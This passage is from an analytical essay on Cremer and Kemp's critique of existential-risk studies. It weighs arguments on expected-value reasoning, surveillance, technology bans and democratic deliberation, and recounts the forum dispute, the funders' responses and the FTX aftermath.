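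They get a detail wrong. The passage comes from Bostrom's 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where 10⁵⁴ is a number of life-years lived by simulated minds. Bostrom converts it to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom's own arithmetic is also wrong:

- A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives.
- One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
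- Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives.
- A hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰.

Bostrom's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. Yet the mistake doesn't change the conclusion, which is a good reason to worry about this kind of argument, because it means the advice barely depends on the estimate of how much an action reduces the risk.

Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to be a wizard who will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal gives this only a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true. His expected gain is still 1,000 happy days, so he should apparently hand over the wallet. If he is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more days.

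Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold, below which people would ignore a danger however large the stakes. John Halstead, whose views on climate risk Beard's team had disputed, objected on the forum that this would also count against voting, since in most US states a single vote has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. He added that Bostrom and other proponents of the approach had been the first to point out the problem in academic work and were doing most of the research on it. A threshold could also lead people to ignore a hundred separate dangers that each fall just below it but together are quite likely.

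Most arguments for working on AI risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough for the sake of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp reply that the 1% estimate is itself doubtful, and that the argument doesn't settle what to do about dangers that really are very unlikely. Both points are fair, but the first is a reason to get better estimates rather than to stop multiplying probabilities by stakes.

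### Emergency powers and surveillance

The paper's most serious charge is that research on existential risk could make the world more dangerous. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of responding to a threat with emergency powers that strengthen their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Act's provisions became a basis for mass surveillance. In response to nuclear weapons, the country gave its president sole power to launch them. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments that handle disasters badly may also be more likely to use emergency powers.

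The history is good evidence that governments abuse fear, but much weaker evidence against the techno-utopian approach in particular, because none of these governments needed transhumanism or strong longtermism to justify what they did. Cremer and Kemp say that any approach to existential risk could be misused this way, but they think the techno-utopian approach is especially vulnerable because almost any sacrifice looks small beside 10⁵² lives.

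The chief example in "Democratising Risk" is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people would do it and destroy cities. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual or solve global problems together. Devastation here means at least 15% of humanity dead, or world output cut by more than half for over a decade.

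Bostrom then considered ways to protect such a world. In one, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software would look for suspicious activity and alert officers who could send the police. Cremer and Kemp wrote that Bostrom "argues for the need for" such surveillance, and called it his "preferred solution".

Forum readers called this uncharitable, and they are right about what Bostrom wrote. He treated the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, described how surveillance could entrench despots, and did not judge whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a later forum essay, claimed that he thought mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. That is too narrow, because Bostrom wrote in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal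 with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require worldwide real-time surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the technology exists.

Cremer replied that it doesn't matter whether Bostrom was speculating, only how readers understand him. He had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had promoted the idea in a magazine article and a TED talk. This worry is reasonable, but it differs from the paper's claim. It also needs evidence that some official or politician has used the idea to justify surveillance, and Cremer and Kemp gave none.

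### Bans or careful ordering

If technology creates most of the risk, an obvious response is to stop developing the dangerous kinds. Cremer and Kemp thought the field had dismissed this option because it assumed that progress was unstoppable, or because its idea of a good future required advanced technology. They pointed out that researchers were often willing to restrict dangerous biology but not AI, which is central to the techno-utopian future. *The Precipice* recommended research on making AI safe over delaying its development.

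The field's usual alternative was differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp asked how anyone could know years ahead which inventions would be dangerous, and why adjusting the speed of many linked technologies would be easier than a ban. A commenter called Rubi complained that they had ignored the case for differential development. Cremer answered that there was too little peer-reviewed evidence to make it a cornerstone of policy, and that a broad paper couldn't deal with every counterargument.

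Bostrom makes part of the case in his 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds. He argues that the order of inventions matters even if all of them arrive eventually, and that a single researcher or funder can act on this without waiting for a global agreement. His position is also closer to Cremer and Kemp's than it looks. They quote him, from a magazine version of the argument, as calling it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain technologies. In the 2019 paper, he uses these words about stopping technological development altogether, and then says that giving up particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense, such as work on a cheaper way of enriching uranium. A targeted ban is therefore a form of differential development. It also requires someone to predict which technologies are dangerous, so Cremer and Kemp's first question applies to their own proposal.

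Cremer and Kemp argue that bans can work, citing the 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. AI is a much harder case because companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from it. Another commenter pointed out that Cremer and Kemp distrust strong global governance, yet the United States, China and Russia are unlikely to all give up a powerful technology without it.

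The paper's most dated complaint is that people rarely consider halting AI. One forum reader disputed this at the time, saying that proposals to stop or regulate AI were common in the effective altruism community, though another asked whether any were public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's organisations, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill has not become law, but halting AI is now an ordinary subject of political argument.

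### Would democracy choose better?

Cremer and Kemp propose bringing more kinds of people into the field and putting its policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies, then a wider group of citizens. They give three reasons: the future belongs to everyone, democracies make better decisions, and voters can block extreme measures.

The second reason relies on a mathematical result by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, each problem-solver starts from a possible solution and improves it until stuck. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. The model assumes that for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it. A large enough group drawn at random will then almost certainly include someone who can get past each sticking point, so it reaches the best solution. A group of the best individual performers may not,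 because they tend to be alike and get stuck in the same places.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this to argue that large, inclusive groups will on average make better decisions than a wise few, because more people bring more ways of thinking. Cremer and Kemp follow Landemore and write that a diverse group "will show greater accuracy" than a less diverse one. Page is more careful in *Making the Difference*, writing that people with diverse tools *can* outperform people of high ability.

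In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial once its errors are corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that the random group can always find the best answer, while the group of top performers amounts to copies of one person who sometimes can't, so the random group wins. Thompson also found that Hong and Page's computer simulation was unrelated to the theorem and gave no support to its social applications. Those applications have still spread widely. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* mentions a presentation to NASA and a brief to the US Supreme Court.

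Even if Hong and Page's theorem were flawless, it would not fit this problem well, because it assumes that solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better and can check it immediately. Citizens deciding whether to halt AI would disagree about what a good outcome is, and might not find out for decades whether they had chosen well.

The third reason is more persuasive because it only requires voters to refuse to be sacrificed, which doesn't take wisdom. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that an assembly of ordinary citizens would give up a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and that the public is reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they note that many experts find citizens far too risk-averse about nuclear power. If those experts are right, a cautious public could block technologies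 that reduce other dangers, and democracy would carry a response risk of its own.

Rubi's other objection was that future people can't vote, although they have the most to lose from extinction or permanent collapse. Cremer's reply on the forum didn't address this. "Democratising Risk" partly answers it by arguing that voters who want to survive will oppose catastrophes that could kill them, and so protect their descendants as well. That argument works for a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next few decades, but not for harms that begin after today's voters are dead, such as the later effects of slow warming. An assembly could appoint members to speak for future generations, but they would have to guess what people not yet born will want, as the experts whom Cremer and Kemp criticise already do.

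## The dispute over publishing the paper, and its later influence

In July 2021, five months before "Democratising Risk" appeared, the magazine *Current Affairs* published a harsher criticism of the same ideas, Émile Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, had once written a book defending longtermism and had spent several months at CSER as a visiting scholar.

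### Torres's essays

Torres started from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself uncontrollably. Torres thought longtermism explained the remark. Suppose someone can either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled nearby galaxies. That fraction is 10 billion people, so anyone who only counts how many people benefit will choose the future people. By the same arithmetic, almost any disaster that humanity survives looks small. Torres argued that this reasoning gives rich people a moral excuse to neglect poverty and climate change.

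Torres published a second essay that year, *Against longtermism*, in the magazine *Aeon*, calling longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

A long reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Torres had cut important qualifications from quotations. Torres left out the words "for standard utilitarians" from Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. Bostrom had also called a recoverable collapse of civilisation a "small misstep for mankind", but he suggested in the next sentence that people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. On climate, the reply pointed out that longtermists had helped send millions of dollars to climate charities. They put more effort into other risks partly because climate change already attracted $5–9 billion in philanthropy, while nuclear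 security had no major funder.

The reply is right about the quotations, which make Bostrom look more callous than he was. But the quotations matter less to Torres's main argument, which is about what follows if someone accepts total utilitarianism and the enormous estimates of future people. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Torres also quotes, wrote that people evaluating actions can often begin by ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years of effects. Torres did not show, however, that this reasoning had led any donor to give up on climate change. A donor who wanted to fund only neglected problems might make the same choices without thinking about 10²³ future people.

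### How the paper was written

"Democratising Risk" grew out of a draft by Torres and Kemp. Cremer, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, confirmed that she was invited to look at it in December 2020. She found the arguments promising but wanted to rewrite both the tone and the content. She wanted to start a discussion among effective altruists, whereas she thought Torres wanted to turn other people against the movement. Torres had also published large parts of the draft as a short book. The three agreed to stop working together, and Cremer and Kemp cited the book where they drew on it. Cremer acknowledged that she and Kemp had also worried that readers would dismiss the arguments because of Torres's name.

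Cremer and Kemp posted the 28th version of the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because Cremer and Kemp expected them to be sceptical. By their account, many reviewers argued fairly and improved the paper, but others accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication. Senior scholars told them in private that criticising central figures could cost researchers their funding from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and had considered publishing it anonymously.

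They did not name the people who had tried to stop them or publish any of the correspondence, so outsiders cannot check their account. Some readers later wondered whether the hostility was really about Torres. Cremer answered that the people she had described knew nothing of the early draft.

They did name one reviewer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's Executive Director. Cremer reported that he had called the paper a polemic several times. He had also advised them to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with the alternatives. She thought these suggestions conflicted and would have left them with a paper that was no longer a critique. The suggestions need not conflict, since a shorter paper could have compared several ways of answering one question, such as whether to assess risks hazard by hazard.

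Ó hÉigeartaigh commented briefly on the forum to deny another user's insinuation that he was behind Rubi's critical comments. He said that he was on leave, had not read the final paper, and imagined it was much better than the draft he had seen. He neither confirmed nor disputed Cremer's description of his criticisms.

### What the funders said

Several funders replied in the same discussion. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and invited people to email him if they wanted money for in-depth criticism of the movement or of longtermism. Nick Beckstead, who moved from Open Philanthropy to head the FTX Foundation around this time, wrote that he would not count such criticism as a "black mark" in any funding decision. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".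 The head of EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, also wanted to pay for critiques.

Aaron Gertler, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, thought the fears were unwarranted. The foundation had regularly given grants to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, and he found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. CSER did not appear in the foundation's grants database, and he could find no sign of funding from it after 2015, so there was apparently no current funding to cut.

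This is a good argument against the fear that CSER would lose an existing grant over the paper. It is weaker against the fear of losing a future grant, which may worry a centre without one more than a centre that already has one. Cremer mostly agreed with Gertler about the foundation itself. She had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite of what they feared. She was concerned about people lower down, who had influence over junior researchers' jobs and money and had acted as though the funders would retaliate.

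The funders' statements do not contradict Cremer's account, because a chilling effect requires only that people expect to be punished, and there is some evidence that they did. One commenter stayed anonymous because they thought open disagreement would destroy their chances of a job or a grant in the movement. Cremer also said that people who agreed with the paper had thanked her privately but did not want to be named. This evidence does not show how common the fear was, because people who kept quiet for other reasons, or had no criticisms, would not have written to her.

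Promises cannot easily remove the fear either. If a foundation rejects nine applications in ten, a critic who is turned down cannot know whether the criticism made any difference, and the foundation may not know either. One person who recommends grants wrote that criticising orthodoxy counted strongly in an applicant's favour "so long as it's well argued", but people tend to find arguments better when they like the conclusion.

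Rubi raised the opposite danger, that funders might keep paying for poor work for fear of looking like censors. Rubi also thought funders had a responsibility not to spread harmful and wrong ideas. Several readers found this alarming and said that people should answer bad ideas with arguments.

A case from another part of the movement shows how hard it can be to tell disagreement from dismissal. Michael Plant, who founded a research institute on happiness, said he had told the charity evaluator GiveWell about once a year since 2015 that it might be undervaluing mental health. He came to feel that staff thought he was a crank. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had investigated ways of raising happiness in 2015, found serious problems with the studies, and moved on. The foundation had published some conversation notes but no report, so Plant had not seen these objections and could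 hardly have answered them.

### Proposals for reform

Cremer's forum post ended with a list of proposed changes to the movement, including breaking up its large funders, protecting whistleblowers and giving ordinary members some control over grants. One reader went through the list item by item and found most of it too vague to judge. The reader asked who would break up the large funders, since most are private foundations, and where organisations would find other money. The reader also doubted that academic peer review was better than open discussion on the forum, and thought small donors' preferences should inform large donors' expert judgement but not replace it. Another commenter thought direct democracy was a very bad way to run anything that has to get things done.

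*EA Structural Reforms*, a document that Cremer wrote for the funders with input from Kemp, is more specific. It divides the proposals into those she was fairly sure about and those that needed more research. The first group included:

- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers
- a public list of each institution's funders, and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grant-making
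- a cut of 50% within five years in each institution's reliance on effective altruist money
- collective decisions on grants within five years, after trials with small sums in a safe cause area
- a yearly forum where members vote on their worries about the central organisations, which promise in advance to address the top ones

The second group included full access for good journalists, a survey of intellectual diversity, and a "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruist and other philanthropic institutions. Cremer also wanted to consider taking strategic, hiring and funding decisions away from individual directors.

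The small trials answer part of the objection about expertise. Cremer wanted subject experts to take part in every collective decision, and in one trial a random sample of members would only evaluate what an existing committee had decided. That would take few resources and could show whether members and committees disagree. It would do less about the movement's narrowness, since the sample would include only effective altruists, though some versions of the proposal would include outsiders. The 50% target would not guarantee independence, because an institution could meet it by replacing one dominant donor with another from outside the movement.

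Cremer says she met MacAskill, emailed him further steps and offered to advise whoever led the project. According to her, he said he was busy and would pass the proposals to his team, and she heard nothing more.

### After the collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the effective altruism movement's largest funders, and he soon faced criminal charges. Carmichael (2023) observed in *Questioning the analytical methods of Effective Altruism* that the collapse drew new attention to long-standing criticisms of the movement. Journalists took an interest in Cremer. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article published that month, opened with her conversion to the movement as a student-age idealist who had once sold fair-trade coffee for charity.

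In her January 2023 Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) recalled saying on a podcast six months before the crash that effective altruism had a great hunger for power and was blind to it. She called for a humbler and more decentralised movement. In a forum discussion that Griffes (2023) started about the article, one reader thought many of her concerns were legitimate and noted that she did not consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main cause of what Bankman-Fried had done.

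Her reforms probably would not have prevented the FTX disaster. Customers lost money because of what happened inside a company, whereas her whistleblower scheme was for members of effective altruist organisations. A five-year plan to reduce dependence on the movement's donors would have been less than a year old. CarlaZoeC replied that people who asked only about FTX were missing the point, because the measures were standard protections against many kinds of misconduct. They might also have reduced the damage, for instance if people with doubts about Bankman-Fried had felt able to share them with those planning their lives around his grants.

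FTX had adopted one idea that Cremer liked, called regranting, in which it gave other people money to distribute as they saw fit. This spread the decisions among more people, but all the money still came from one source. Diversifying income mattered more here than decentralising decisions, because the regranters had nothing left to distribute when that source failed.

A more direct example of an unheeded warning came in 2022, when the movement held a contest for criticism of itself. One entrant, writing under a pseudonym for fear of career damage, warned about conflicts of interest and the dangers of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing. Most entries to any contest lose, so this doesn't prove that the judges disliked the message, but inviting criticism clearly did not ensure that people acted on good criticism.

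### Influence on the Centre and the field

The paper's influence is easiest to document among effective altruists. More than a dozen later forum posts linked to Cremer's, though a link does not necessarily mean agreement. One, in November 2022, called for an independent investigation into whether the movement's leaders had known about the likely fraud at FTX. In January 2023 about ten anonymous members published a critique of more than 20,000 words, most of it written before FTX collapsed. They used Cremer and Kemp's term "techno-utopian approach" for part of what they called the movement's orthodoxy, and argued that the movement welcomed small technical criticisms but resisted deeper ones.

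Better evidence of a change of mind comes from the person who recommended grants and praised well-argued criticism. After reading the paper, this person put less weight on the idea that technological development is inevitable and wanted more research on how to influence that development. They also came to see the line between "direct" and "indirect" existential risks as crude.

The paper's influence on the contest for criticism is more doubtful. In his reply to Cremer and Kemp, MacAskill had offered money for critical work, and the contest came within a year, so some influence is plausible. But the movement had encouraged criticism before, and the timing alone does not show that the paper led to the contest.

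Researchers at CSER later examined their own community. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) used a method called ParEvo to explore how the field of global risk might develop. Participants wrote branching stories about the future in rounds, chose which storylines to continue, and then evaluated the stories. The team believed that nobody had applied such methods to the field's own future before, although its members often recommended them to others. The 14 authors included Kemp and people from the Red Cross and the philanthropic organisation Effective Giving.

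Beard and colleagues analysed the stories under three themes: conflict and rapprochement, who brings about change, and what the outcomes are. They concluded that the community needed ways of resolving conflicts, better plans for how its research might interact with actual risks, and more thought about its goals and how to measure progress. Such stories show participants' hopes and worries, not what is likely to happen. The concern with conflict fits the events of 2021, but neither that nor Kemp's involvement is evidence that "Democratising Risk" prompted the study.

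In September 2024 the paper by Cremer and Kemp became the second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which brought its argument to readers who would never visit the forum. The chapter's summary suggests that abandoning the techno-utopian approach would make the field more democratic and diverse. Cremer had been milder on the forum in 2021, when she said that people who believed in the approach should be free to continue with it, as long as nobody pressured everyone else to do the same. By the time of the reprint, Kemp was a fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Studies, but he had continued to write papers with CSER researchers after publishing the critique.

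It is harder to say whether the field has become more diverse. The anonymous critics of 2023 described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off Western family, with a degree in philosophy, mathematics, computing or economics. This was a caricature drawn from experience, and it described a movement that only partly overlaps with existential risk studies. A fair test would compare the disciplines, countries and moral views of the field's researchers before and after 2021. Even a clear increase in diversity might not be due to Cremer and Kemp, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought many new people to the subject for other reasons.
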